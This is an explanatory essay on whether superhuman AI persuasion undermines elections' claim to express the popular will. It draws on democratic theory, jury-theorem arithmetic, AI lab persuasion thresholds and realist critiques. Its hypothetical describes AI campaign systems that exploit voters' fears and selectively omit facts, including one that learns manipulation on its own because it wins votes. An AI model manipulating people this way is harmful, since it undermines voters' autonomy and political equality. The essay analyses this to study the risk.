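# Superhuman Persuasion and Whether Elections Can Still Express the Popular Will

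## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Elections are usually justified on the grounds that votes express the judgments of the people who cast them. Superhuman persuasion, meaning persuasion stronger than that of the best human persuaders under comparable conditions, puts that justification in doubt. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems can change political opinions more effectively than citizens can evaluate or resist the persuasion, votes may come to express the judgments of whoever runs the systems. Worries about mass persuasion long predate AI. Herodotus observed that Aristagoras, who wanted Greek help against Persia, failed to persuade the king of Sparta but then succeeded with the Athenians. Herodotus concluded that a crowd is easier to deceive than one person (Noggle, 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*).

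### An honest count

Suppose a million people vote in a presidential election between two candidates, Alder and Birch. With ordinary campaigning on both sides, Birch would win by 510,000 votes to 490,000. But Alder's campaign uses AI systems that talk with voters by text message and persuade far better than anything Birch's campaign has. By election day, 15,000 people who would have voted for Birch have switched to Alder. Officials count every ballot correctly, and Alder wins by 505,000 to 495,000.

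The election passes most of the usual tests of fairness. Each adult had one vote of equal weight, and nobody bribed or threatened a voter. Everyone, including the 15,000, could have marked either name in the booth. In *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2025) sort the effects of AI into epistemic ones (on citizens' ability to make competent political choices), material ones (on mechanisms such as elections) and foundational ones (on the principles beneath them). Alder's victory involves no material damage, so an election observer would find nothing to report.

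The result may have lost its connection to what the voters think, and the election may have become less equal. Every citizen had one vote, but the people who controlled Alder's systems also influenced 15,000 more. The philosopher Thomas Christiano worries about this kind of imbalance in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022), where some people have the means to run algorithmic persuasion and the sophistication to be immune to it, while others are exposed to it.

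The "may" is there because the case leaves open what the systems told people. Perhaps they accurately told the 15,000 that Birch planned to close rural hospitals, an issue those voters cared about, and the voters hadn't known about the plan. Or perhaps they inferred each voter's fears from their messages and tied those fears to Birch. The tally is the same either way, so telling the two versions apart requires some vocabulary.

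### The basic terms

The *popular will* is what citizens, taken together, want or judge best. If most residents of a city have wanted a tram line for years, that is a clear example. Theorists disagree about whether a popular will exists before an election and the vote measures it, or whether the campaign and the vote create it.

The political scientist William Riker gave one reason for doubt with the example of a flying club whose chairperson arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease so that the chairperson's favourite won. This works when preferences run in a circle. Suppose a third of a city council ranks tram above bus above road, another third ranks bus above road above tram, and the rest rank road above tram above bus. Two thirds then prefer the tram to the bus, two thirds prefer the bus to the road, and two thirds prefer the road to the tram, so whoever sets the order of the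 votes can pick the winner. In Noggle's account, Riker concluded that such a group has no single preference for anyone to hijack. No circle can form with only two candidates, so Alder did have a majority on election day, but Birch would have had it without the AI systems.

*Democratic legitimacy* is the property that gives an elected government the right to rule. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a government has that right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) credits the sociologist Max Weber with the most influential account of this kind. Either the right or the belief can exist without the other. After Donald Trump falsely claimed that his opponents had stolen the 2020 US presidential election, people who accepted the claim stopped believing in the winner's right to govern, but their disbelief did not weaken that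 right. A ruler who rigs a count without anyone noticing lacks the right to govern, even though people believe he has it.

Research on AI in campaigns often concerns the belief that a government is legitimate. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), for instance, examines how people in the United States and Britain evaluate campaigns that use AI to contact voters. These evaluations matter because a government that few people accept will struggle to govern. But they cannot settle whether Alder has a right to the presidency. AI systems persuasive enough to win 15,000 votes might also persuade the public to accept the result, and that acceptance would then be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

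*Persuasion* is the use of messages, without force or payment, to change what someone believes, wants or does. A canvasser who shows a voter that Birch opposed new flood defences is persuading her, but one who hands her twenty dollars is not. Appeals to emotion also count as persuasion, and they need not be sinister. Winston Churchill meant many of his wartime speeches to stir emotion, and few people would call that manipulative.

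*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by exploiting a flaw in the listener's reasoning which the listener does not notice or cannot correct. The definition follows Christiano, who adds that the manipulator knows the persuasion depends on the flaw, and that the two parties' aims conflict, so that without the flaw the listener would have decided differently. Suppose a campaign knows that a certain voter tends to infer guilt from association. It manipulates that voter if it tells them only that Birch once shared a platform with a fraudster, even though the statement is true.

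Across an electorate, manipulation does not have to work often. Christiano describes an "objective" form that goes out impersonally to many people and succeeds with only a few of them. It is worthwhile for the manipulator if those few add up to enough people, and 15,000 in a million was enough for Alder. Christiano excludes people who had every means of seeing through the appeal and were merely reckless. He thinks their case is also a problem for democracy, but not a threat to political equality.

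Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes accounts of it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and each is hard to fit to some familiar example. Nagging is hard to describe as trickery, since its target can see what is happening. The stock political example is the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voice insinuates that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, would start a war. Noggle finds it hard to say what is deceptive about the appeal to fear. On Christiano's definition, whether the advertisement was manipulative would depend on whether the fear interfered with viewers' reasoning or was a fair response to a real risk. His definition also excludes gerrymandering, the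 redrawing of electoral districts for party advantage, which many people call manipulation but which changes nobody's mind.

A persuader can be strong without being manipulative, and manipulative without being strong. A system could out-persuade every human by telling people relevant truths faster than any human can, and a crude leaflet can manipulate people even if it fools only a few. Calling Alder's systems superhuman therefore does not, by itself, accuse Alder of anything.

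### How strong is superhuman?

Writers on AI use "superhuman persuasion" for abilities of very different strength. The most modest is beating expert humans in a given medium. AI has done this in text conversation, where it out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). A win in one medium doesn't necessarily carry over to others, such as rallies, television and talk between friends.

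A *decisive persuasive advantage* is a lead in persuasive power large enough for its holder to win an election it would otherwise have lost. Whether a campaign has one depends on its rivals and on the race as much as on its technology. Every voter who switches takes one vote from Birch and gives one to Alder, so Alder can overcome a deficit of 20,000 if just over 10,000 people, about one voter in a hundred, switch. If Birch had started 200,000 votes ahead, the same systems would still have changed 15,000 minds, but Alder would have lost. If Birch's campaign had rented systems just as good, their effects might have cancelled out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a very persuasive AI may also fail to reach the people it is supposed to persuade. In a close race, a persuader no better than a competent canvasser could be decisive if it cost almost nothing to run and the other side had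 no equivalent. Nobody has yet shown that any campaign, company or AI system holds a decisive persuasive advantage.

Irresistible persuasion would go much further and bring almost anyone to believe or do almost anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which the company graded the dangers of its own models, used "superhuman" only for something close to this. The lowest grade on its persuasion scale was content about as effective as a low-quality article, and the second was content on a par with typical human writing or conversation. The third was the effect of a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. Only the top grade, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, counted as a superhuman threat. OpenAI therefore placed the risk to elections one grade below irresistible persuasion.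 No system has come near the top grade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 52% of the people who began opposed to the position at issue still did not support it after talking with the AI.

AI companies have not settled on where to draw the line. OpenAI later revised its framework, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no society-wide response could cope with persuasion of the top grade. Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. A model could meet it without being irresistible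 or even more persuasive than humans, which seems sensible if the concern is the model's effects rather than whether it outperforms people.

### A normative question and an empirical one

Whether elections can still express the popular will depends partly on what must be true of votes for them to give the winner authority, which is a normative question, and partly on how far persuasion can move results, which is an empirical one. People often argue about both at once, and the case of Alder and Birch shows why it helps to separate them.

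If a perfect study of Alder's victory established that exactly 15,000 people switched because of the AI systems and that Birch would otherwise have won, two readers who accepted every figure could still disagree about whether Alder may govern, and more data would not settle it. One thinks a vote counts because a free adult cast it, whatever led up to it. The other agrees with the philosopher Assaf Sharon, whom Noggle quotes, that manipulated judgments "express no independent will", and believes Alder has no right to hold office.

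A theory of where authority comes from might settle the question, but the existing theories disagree. John Locke rested political authority on consent, which manipulation can undermine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that a patient whose doctor manipulated them into treatment has not validly consented to it, and the same reasoning seems to apply to voters. Joseph Raz instead held that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own assessment. On that account, Alder's legitimacy would seem to depend on how well Alder governs, and the history of the 15,000 votes would matter only so far as it affected that.

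Someone can also answer the normative question first, concluding that votes won by manipulation confer no authority without knowing whether a campaign has ever won that way. If Alder's systems had manipulated only 4,000 voters into switching, Birch would still have won, by 506,000 to 494,000. The objection to those 4,000 votes would be as strong or as weak as before, and the voters would have the same complaint against Alder's campaign. Only the empirical answer would change, because the persuasion would not have decided who governs.

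Both questions require a baseline that is hard to define. The claim that the systems moved 15,000 votes compares the result with how people would have voted otherwise. The claim that they manipulated anyone assumes a choice that the person would have made without interference, which the political theorist Robert Goodin called the person's "putative will". But Birch's 510,000 votes would also have had causes, including parents, newspapers and television advertisements, so there may never have been an untouched popular will for Alder's systems to displace.

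### The main views

One view is that a vote has authority only if it expresses the voter's own judgment. A political view counts as the voter's own judgment if the voter holds it for reasons they can weigh and revise, even if someone else first supplied those reasons. Democratic realists, who count the economist Joseph Schumpeter as a forerunner, answer that voters mostly follow group loyalties, leaders and recent conditions, so the popular will was always manufactured and AI only changes who manufactures it. Others hold that elections stay legitimate as long as rival persuaders can answer one another, however good they all become. Advocates of sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot, would move some decisions to small bodies of ordinary citizens who hear the evidence at length. They argue that mass persuasion cannot reach these citizens as easily.

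## The view that a vote has authority only if it is the voter's own judgment

Whether Alder's AI systems damaged Alder's right to govern depends on what votes are for, and democratic theorists have four main answers. Epistemic theorists treat votes as evidence about which choice is better. Deliberative theorists see an election as the last step in a public exchange of reasons. Authorisation theorists hold that voters give someone permission to rule, and egalitarians regard the vote as each citizen's equal share of political power. Democratic realists doubt that voters have judgments of their own. All four groups assume that voters do, but they mean different things by it, so a persuader can violate one theory's requirement while meeting those of the other three.

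### Votes as evidence

Epistemic theorists think that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that elections earn some of their authority by tending to find the better ones. They often rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states its two assumptions in modern form:

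- Competence: every member has the same probability of voting for the correct option, and that probability is greater than one half.
- Independence: the fact that one member voted correctly does not change the probability that another did.

If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (if the number of members stays odd, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1.

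The philosopher David Estlund works through a group of three in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994). Each voter is right two thirds of the time. The chance that all three are right is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, which adds 12/27. The majority is therefore right 20/27 of the time, about 74%, while a single voter manages 67%. For *n* voters who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum, over every *h* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

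C(*n*, *h*) × *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *h*)

where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *n*.

In a large electorate, the majority is very likely to be right even if each voter is barely better than a coin toss. Suppose there are 10,001 voters, each right 51% of the time. On average, about 5,101 of them vote correctly, 100 more than the 5,001 needed for a majority. The standard deviation is √(10,001 × 0.51 × 0.49), or about 50 votes. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls at least two standard deviations below average. That happens about 2% of the time, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. With only 250 voters of the same quality, Estlund puts the figure at 62%.

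The theorem requires only that each voter be right slightly more often than wrong and that voters' mistakes not coincide. Voters need not deliberate, follow the news closely or be able to explain their choice.

### What happens when 5% follow one persuader

Suppose that 500 of the 10,001 voters, about 5%, vote as a single persuader tells them, and that the persuader is right half the time. The other 9,501 vote independently, as before. On average 4,846 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 49.

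| | Correct votes needed from the 9,501 | Correct votes expected from them | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persuader is right | 4,501 | 4,846 | Almost 100% |
| The persuader is wrong | 5,001 | 4,846 | About 0.07% |

When the persuader is right, the 500 followers all vote for the correct side, which loses only if the number of independent voters who choose correctly falls seven standard deviations below average. When the persuader is wrong, that number has to be more than three standard deviations above average for the correct side to win. The persuader is right half the time, so the majority is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0007, or about 50%. This is no better than a coin toss, even though 95% of the voters are as likely to be right as before.

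The damage comes almost entirely from the correlation between the followers' votes, rather than from the drop in their individual accuracy from 51% to 50%. Suppose the same 500 people ignore the persuader and each toss a coin of their own. As individuals they are exactly as unreliable as the followers, but about 250 of them vote each way, so their errors mostly cancel out and the majority of the whole electorate is still right about 97% of the time. Separate coins lower the electorate's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while a shared coin lowers it by about 48.

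Such a small bloc can have this effect because the other voters are so evenly divided. The independent voters favour the correct side by only 190 votes on average, which is fewer than the 500 in the bloc. If they were right 55% of the time, the average lead would be 950 votes, and the majority would almost always be right whatever the persuader said. The example therefore depends on the voters having little grasp of the question.

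In the original example, the majority ends up about as reliable as the persuader. A persuader who was right 90% of the time would lower the majority's reliability from 98% to about 90%, but one who was right 99.9% of the time would raise it.

Real electorates never meet Condorcet's independence condition. The secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters still share evidence, language and ways of framing a problem, which make them right or wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the condition "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, on which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In their model, voters do well when the shared evidence points the right way and badly when it misleads, and it points the right way more often than it misleads. Adding voters makes the majority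 more accurate, but only up to the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth (leaving aside evidence that points neither way). An AI system that supplied most voters with their evidence would therefore limit how accurate the majority could be, however many people voted.

### Votes as the result of public reasoning

Deliberative theorists care about how people arrive at their votes as well as whether the votes are right. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a late statement of the view in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). He argued that once people stopped believing God had appointed their rulers, democratic states had to draw their legitimacy from the procedure by which citizens make decisions. He thought the procedure could supply it only if everyone whom a decision may affect can take part as an equal and the decision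 depends on the reasons people put forward beforehand. Citizens can then presume that a majority decision is rationally acceptable, because the relevant topics, information and proposals have come up for discussion, with arguments on both sides. Habermas called this presumption falsifiable, so evidence that the discussion never took place would count against the result.

He did not expect every voter to deliberate like a participant in a seminar. People vote alone, and he thought only state institutions, above all parliaments, could come close to meeting both conditions. He asked voters to form their opinions within a public discussion open to all of them, and he gave the press and broadcasters much of the responsibility for sifting the claims of parties and interest groups before citizens hear them. He was already worried that social media was breaking this discussion up into semi-public,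 self-enclosed conversations. An AI system that talks privately with a million voters breaks it up much further, because journalists and rival candidates don't hear what it tells each voter and so cannot object.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen, whose *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) helped found the deliberative approach, put more weight on equality. In a passage that Fabienne Peter quotes in *Deliberative Democracy*, he describes a democratic association as one that justifies its terms through "public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". According to a passage in Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), he later argued that in practice this requires some basis for confidence that joint reasoning will shape the use of power, and that gross inequalities of power undermine that confidence. Cohen also thought that powerful parties must be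 unable to walk away. A firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere has little reason to accept the outcome of a discussion about labour standards. A campaign that can win without answering its opponents seems to be in a similar position, since it can join public argument when that suits it and ignore it otherwise.

### Votes as permission to rule

Authorisation theorists ask whether the people who live under a government gave it the power it uses. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2025), the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali list authorisation as a democratic value separate from equality and from collective intelligence, their term for people's ability to make good choices together. Citizens authorise those who act on their behalf, and hold them to account, through a decision procedure to which each may contribute equally. In *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy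 Coherent?*, Cristina Lafont states the underlying ideal in the familiar form that the governed are the law's authors as well as its subjects.

This view does not require voters to judge accurately. A patient's refusal of an operation counts even if the reason is foolish, and a citizen who votes for Alder because she likes Alder's voice has likewise authorised Alder, though an epistemic theorist would prefer a more considered vote. But the vote must be her own act, and manipulation can prevent that, just as it invalidates a patient's consent. If Alder's systems manipulated all 15,000 voters who switched, their ballots authorised nobody, and without them Birch leads by 495,000 votes to 490,000.

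The analogy with medicine is imperfect, because the 495,000 people who voted for Birch did not consent to Alder either, yet Alder may govern them after an ordinary win. An authorisation theorist has to say that citizens accept the procedure, and that the procedure authorises the winner. On this view, manipulation wrongs the losing voters as well as the people it fools, because the losing voters agreed to give way to the judgments of a majority of their fellow citizens, and Alder's campaign replaced 15,000 of those judgments with its own.

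### Votes as equal shares of power

Christiano starts from the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power. He accepts an inequality only if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. Equal votes provide part of this power, but citizens also need what he calls informational power, which is the ability to understand and spread political information. He compares a voter without this understanding to a car owner who does not know how to drive or where to go.

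Christiano borrows from the economist Anthony Downs the idea that people gather information until learning more is no longer worth the time and effort. Most citizens have little time for politics, so they reach that point early. Christiano does not think this makes them foolish. He takes medicine without reading the research on it, and he is safe because he knows people who understand it better and because most doctors show restraint with frightened patients. Someone who needs urgent treatment, knows no medicine and deals only with a seller of expensive therapies is easy to manipulate, and Christiano thinks many voters are in roughly that position.

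Christiano explains why with a simple model of employers and employees. Employers need to understand law and politics to do their jobs, so they pick up a lot of political information without looking for it and pass it on to one another over dinner. Employees in his model do simple work, have no union and no say in how the firm runs, and talk mostly to people in the same position. They hear about politics mainly from television and social media, and have fewer tools for judging what they hear. The gap then tends to widen, because people who already know something can see what they are missing. Christiano stresses that employees are no less intelligent and can tell when something harms their interests, but they have less sense of how the political system connects to those interests.

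The better-off also pay for most political communication, and on average they want different outcomes from those worse off, such as less redistribution. So those who fund political messages often have aims that conflict with those of the people least able to check those messages. What Christiano calls objective manipulation occurs under these conditions.

He defines manipulation as knowingly using a flaw in someone's reasoning that the person cannot see or correct. This is only a sufficient condition for wrongful manipulation, which may take other forms. He arrived at it by rejecting three other definitions. If manipulation were any influence that fails to engage a person's reason properly, someone who sincerely passed on a bad argument would be a manipulator. If it had to damage the listener's reasoning, the definition would miss manipulators who use an existing weakness. It also cannot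 be indifference to whether the listener ends up with good reasons, because some manipulators regret what they do and would have preferred to give reasons if they had expected them to work.

In the objective version, which is aimed at many people at once, the organisers may intend to exploit flaws in people's reasoning or may only welcome the result. The second possibility is important for AI because nobody in Alder's campaign would have to decide to frighten anyone. Engineers could train a system to win votes, the system could come to use fear because it works, and the campaign could see the polls improve and leave it running. In Christiano's view, the low-information voters are not merely reckless either, because people cannot look for information they don't know they lack.

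On this account, manipulation harms a person by undermining their ability to reason to a conclusion and by replacing their aims with someone else's. It also makes citizens worse at understanding one another's interests. But Christiano thinks the distinctively democratic wrong is inequality, which arises when a society systematically divides people into manipulators and those they manipulate. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar reach a similar view by a different argument in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021). They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for messages that have a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but predictably shift the behaviour of a large group. They argue that someone who attempts manipulation with little chance of success shows each person less disrespect than someone who is sure to succeed, so nobody in the group is gravely wronged.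 Their main objection is that a few people gain a disturbing amount of power over everyone else.

That argument depends on persuasion being weak. Benn and Lazar were writing about targeted advertising and recommendation algorithms, and judged that such advertising had little effect on any one person. If an AI system had a good chance of changing the mind of each voter it talked to, by their reasoning its attempts would seriously wrong those voters as individuals, and the inequality would be a further problem.

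Christiano calls his own account "extremely speculative". To support it, he cites research that found union members know more about economic issues than other people in the same jobs. This fits his claim that work shapes political knowledge, which is partly why he favours stronger unions and more workplace democracy. But the research does not show that better-informed workers are harder to manipulate, and his argument about algorithms depends on that. He also concedes that campaigns could use the same data and precision to show voters opposing points of view.

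### Three ways to win 15,000 votes

The theories come apart when Alder's campaign wins the same number of votes by different methods.

- The honest campaign tells voters that Birch plans to close rural hospitals. This is true and relevant, and the voters would still have switched if they had heard Birch's whole case.
- The selective campaign tells voters that Birch voted three times against money for their local hospital. This is true, but the campaign leaves out that each bill would have closed the emergency ward. Voters who knew that would have stayed with Birch.
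- The exploitative campaign learns from a voter's messages that she is anxious about a sick parent. It keeps returning to that fear until Birch seems like a danger, although nothing it mentions bears on Birch's plans.

| | Honest | Selective | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Acceptable | Wrong if it leads to the worse choice | Wrong if it leads to the worse choice |
| Deliberative | Acceptable if others can hear and answer it | Wrong unless a reply reaches the same voters | Wrong |
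| Authorisation | Acceptable | Depends on whether the campaign owed voters the missing fact | Wrong |
| Egalitarian | No manipulation, but unequal reach is still a problem | Wrong if voters could not reasonably have found out | Wrong |

Epistemic theorists have the most trouble with the exploitative campaign. If all that counts is how often the majority is right, they would have to welcome a manipulator that was right 99.9% of the time, because it would raise the accuracy of the 10,001 voters in the earlier example. Few of them want to say this. Estlund's later work suggests a way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others but rejects rule by experts, because nobody can identify the experts beyond reasonable doubt and the people they excluded could rightly object. The same objection seems to apply to a reliable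 manipulator, which rules as an expert would, but in secret. However, the objection is no longer purely epistemic, because it rests on what citizens owe one another.

Authorisation theorists disagree about the selective campaign. A doctor who leaves out a serious risk invalidates the patient's consent, because doctors have a duty to disclose such risks. But nobody expects a campaign to present its opponent's case, and Birch is free to supply the missing fact. Whether Alder's 15,000 votes count may then depend on whether Birch had a realistic chance of reaching the same people. A deliberative theorist would say much the same, since Habermas asked for a discussion in which the arguments on both sides come up, and that does not require every speaker to be balanced.

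An egalitarian can accept that the honest campaign manipulated nobody and still object that Alder could hold a million private conversations while Birch could not, since spreading information is half of what Christiano means by informational power. Benn and Lazar think persuasion can be morally objectionable for a different reason, which is that it hides a fact that would weaken it, and that fact can be the method of persuasion itself. Suppose the system mentioned hospitals to one voter and taxes to another because it had predicted what would move each of them. If they would have resisted had they known this, the campaign hid such a fact from them, even though everything it told them about Birch was true.

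Honest persuasion is also harder to distinguish from selective persuasion than the examples suggest, because every campaign leaves things out. The difference here depends on whether voters would have decided differently had they known what was omitted, which nobody can observe directly for a real voter. To estimate it, someone would have to tell a random sample of voters the missing fact and see how many changed their minds.

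### Judging with other people's help

Critics of this view reply that nobody's judgment is independent. People get their politics from parents, friends, churches, unions and newspapers, and they rarely check what they hear. The political philosopher John Rawls thought voters were clearly not independent in Condorcet's sense, since discussion influences them all. If a vote has authority only when the voter decided without influence, no election has ever given anyone the right to govern.

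Part of the answer is Estlund's proof that influence does not always destroy statistical independence. In his example, an opinion leader is right 80% of the time, and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and the chance that one is right is still 60% once we know that the other is. Estlund supposes that they would have been right only 55% of the time if they had ignored the leader. Deferring to a better judge therefore made each voter more likely to be right and left their votes statistically independent. But the example works only if the voters disagree with each other unusually often when the leader is right and always agree with each other when the leader is wrong. Estlund needed only to prove that such a case is possible, and nothing in an ordinary campaign would produce that pattern.

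A judgment can be a person's own without being free of influence. A patient who trusts her doctor can still ask why the doctor recommends a drug, notice if it fails, get a second opinion and change her mind. For her judgment to be her own, it must be responsive to reasons, meaning that it would change if the reasons for it did. The same test separates two of Alder's campaigns. Suppose Birch drops the plan to close rural hospitals a week before the election. Many of the voters who switched because of the honest campaign would switch back, since the plan was their reason for leaving. The voter whose fear for her parent turned her against Birch would not, because the plan had nothing to do with her switch.

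Responsiveness to reasons does not protect a majority's accuracy in the way that Condorcet's independence does. If five hundred careful people weigh the same misleading evidence and all reach the same wrong conclusion, they damage the majority's accuracy as much as five hundred blind followers would. Five hundred people tossing coins would do almost no damage, even though they respond to no reasons. An electorate needs both responsiveness and independence to be reliable and self-governing, but the two can conflict. Discussion, for example, usually makes individuals better informed but also gives them more sources in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that deliberation usually improves judgment but can also spread misleading evidence or set off cascades in which people copy one another's mistakes.

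Defenders of the view add a requirement of equal standing. Benn and Lazar hold that manipulation wrongs people twice, by undermining their autonomy and by treating them as subordinates whose will is for others to use. A persuader could avoid the first wrong and still come close to the second. For example, a company could use an AI system to give every voter sound reasons while controlling which reasons each of them ever hears. The voters would still be responding to reasons, but they would lack the influence that friends have in an ordinary argument, where either can raise a new point and either may be persuaded. Some philosophers would object to the company's power over the voters even if it never used it.

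Neither requirement works well as a test for individual ballots. Many loyal party supporters would vote the same way whatever their candidate promised, and nobody proposes to discard their votes. Responsiveness also comes in degrees, and a skilled persuader might make people feel they had thought a question through when they had not. The requirements make more sense as standards for the conditions in which people vote. Citizens should be able to hear the other side, find out who is addressing them and why, and come to a different view.

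Existing elections already fall short of those standards. Christiano notes that most campaign money usually comes from the richest tenth of the population, who had far more power to spread information than other citizens long before conversational AI systems existed. Alder's systems would widen that inequality, and none of these theorists says how wide it may become before the winner loses the right to govern.

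## The realist view that the popular will was always manufactured

Democratic realists think no electorate has ever met those standards or ever will, because politicians and the press supply most of the opinions elections are supposed to express. On this view, Alder's AI systems do more efficiently what parties and newspapers have always done. The 15,000 voters who switched had no independent will for Alder to override, so anyone who denies Alder's right to govern needs another reason.

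### The manufacture of consent

The phrase "manufacture of consent" comes from Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who wrote propaganda leaflets for the US Army during the First World War and published his account of public opinion in 1922. He started from the fact that people see almost nothing of what their governments deal with. They rely on a picture that someone else has put together, and the news usually reaches them with a hint about how to react. Lippmann thought leaders were usually deceiving themselves when they claimed to have discovered what the public wants, because a programme cannot occur to a million people at once. People do share feelings, such as anger about high prices, and a leader who puts that anger into words can attach it to any of several policies, such as a price freeze, a tax cut or a campaign against landlords.

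Lippmann thought leaders had the most freedom when the results of a policy were distant or slow to appear. During the First World War, France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, the United States and Germany published the losses from a big battle gradually over long periods so that the public could not grasp the total. French soldiers could see the losses for themselves, and in 1917 some of them mutinied.

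In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book, the economist Joseph Schumpeter built a theory of the voter on the same contrast. He attacked the doctrine that the people hold a definite, rational opinion on every question and elect representatives to carry it out. He thought people disagree about ultimate values, which argument cannot reconcile, and that even those who share a goal, such as health, may disagree about what follows from it, such as whether to vaccinate. He argued that the popular will deserves respect only if individual citizens have wills of their own. They would have to know what they want, interpret the facts correctly and draw the right conclusions without the help of pressure groups and propaganda.

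Schumpeter believed people judge fairly well in matters they know at first hand. Shoppers are hard to fool about food, and a grocer can hold a sensible view on street cleaning. He thought people lose this sense of reality when they consider national and foreign affairs. A lawyer who picks apart a brief at work will read political claims in the newspaper without that care. People put more disciplined effort into bridge, where players suffer for their own mistakes, than into politics. Politicians and interest groups can therefore shape, and even create, what voters want. Schumpeter concluded that what we find in politics is mostly "not a genuine but a manufactured will".

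Schumpeter compared the methods used to manufacture the popular will to advertising, but thought they worked better in politics. A pretty face in an advertisement can't sell a bad cigarette for long, because smokers find out what it tastes like. Voters can't test a decision such as going to war in the same way. He made an exception for policies that affect people's own money, such as direct payments and protective tariffs, because voters respond to these quickly.

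Schumpeter also admitted that the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is hard to draw. Shoemakers helped to create the desire for shoes, yet he counted it as genuine because people had worn shoes long enough to know what they wanted from them. So a want created by someone else is manufactured only if the person's own experience has never had a chance to correct it. This test is close to that of responsiveness to reasons, and both are matters of degree.

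### Three voters and no majority

William Riker, whose flying club appeared earlier, thought there might be no popular will even if every voter had firm and independent opinions. His main statement of the case is *Liberalism against Populism* (1982). Suppose a village has money for one project and three people vote on which one to fund.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
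| Voter 1 | School | Clinic | Park |
| Voter 2 | Clinic | Park | School |
| Voter 3 | Park | Clinic | School |

The clinic beats both the school and the park by two votes to one. If this village has a collective will, it is for the clinic. Suppose someone then persuades voter 3 that a school would be slightly more useful than a clinic. Voter 3 still likes the park best, but the school now beats the clinic, the clinic beats the park and the park beats the school, each by two to one. As in the flying club, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

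Riker concluded that votes on three or more options can have arbitrary results, that clever politicians exploit this, and that talk of carrying out the people's will is therefore empty. The example is also encouraging for a persuader, because changing one voter's mind about two options, neither of them her favourite, was enough to destroy a majority.

*Democracy Defended* (2003), by the political theorist Gerry Mackie, reexamined the published examples of such cycles, including Riker's claim that one lay behind the American Civil War, and argued that they did not hold up. Cycles are not especially common even in theory. If every ranking is equally likely, three voters choosing among three options produce a cycle in 12 of 216 possible cases, or about 6%, and the figure rises only to about 9% in a very large electorate. Real opinions also follow patterns that can prevent cycles. In a cycle,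 each option is somebody's last choice. If the options are low, medium and high spending, hardly anyone ranks medium last, so no cycle forms. In the village, nobody ranked the clinic last until the persuader changed voter 3's mind.

Mackie's side of this argument is stronger, at least for ordinary elections. He gives reasons to think that an electorate usually has a majority preference. But this does little to answer Lippmann and Schumpeter, who argued that public opinion is largely manufactured, because a persuader who talked 55% of voters into the same opinion would also produce a coherent majority preference.

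### Voters who adopt their leaders' opinions

The best evidence that voters take their opinions from leaders comes from panel surveys, in which researchers interview the same people several times. Suppose Mary supports Birch in June and opposes rent caps, without knowing that Birch favours them. The campaign then makes rent caps its main subject. If Mary votes on policy, she should switch to Birch's opponent, Alder. If she follows her leader, she will stay with Birch and start supporting rent caps. A single survey in October cannot distinguish these cases, because Mary would agree with her candidate in both. With her June answers as well, researchers can see whether she changed her candidate or her opinion.

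Lenz (2009), in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, used panel surveys to re-examine four cases in which other researchers thought publicity had led voters to judge politicians by a particular issue. He found little evidence that it had. Instead, the publicity had taught some people where the parties or candidates stood, and many of them then adopted the position of the side they already preferred. Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, extended the method to wars, disasters, booms and busts in several countries. Even when an issue became very prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them, and often changed their opinion instead. Many lacked the knowledge to vote on policy at all. According to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University of California, Berkeley, summary of the research, the share of respondents who correctly identified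 the parties' policies in two separate interviews never reached 50%.

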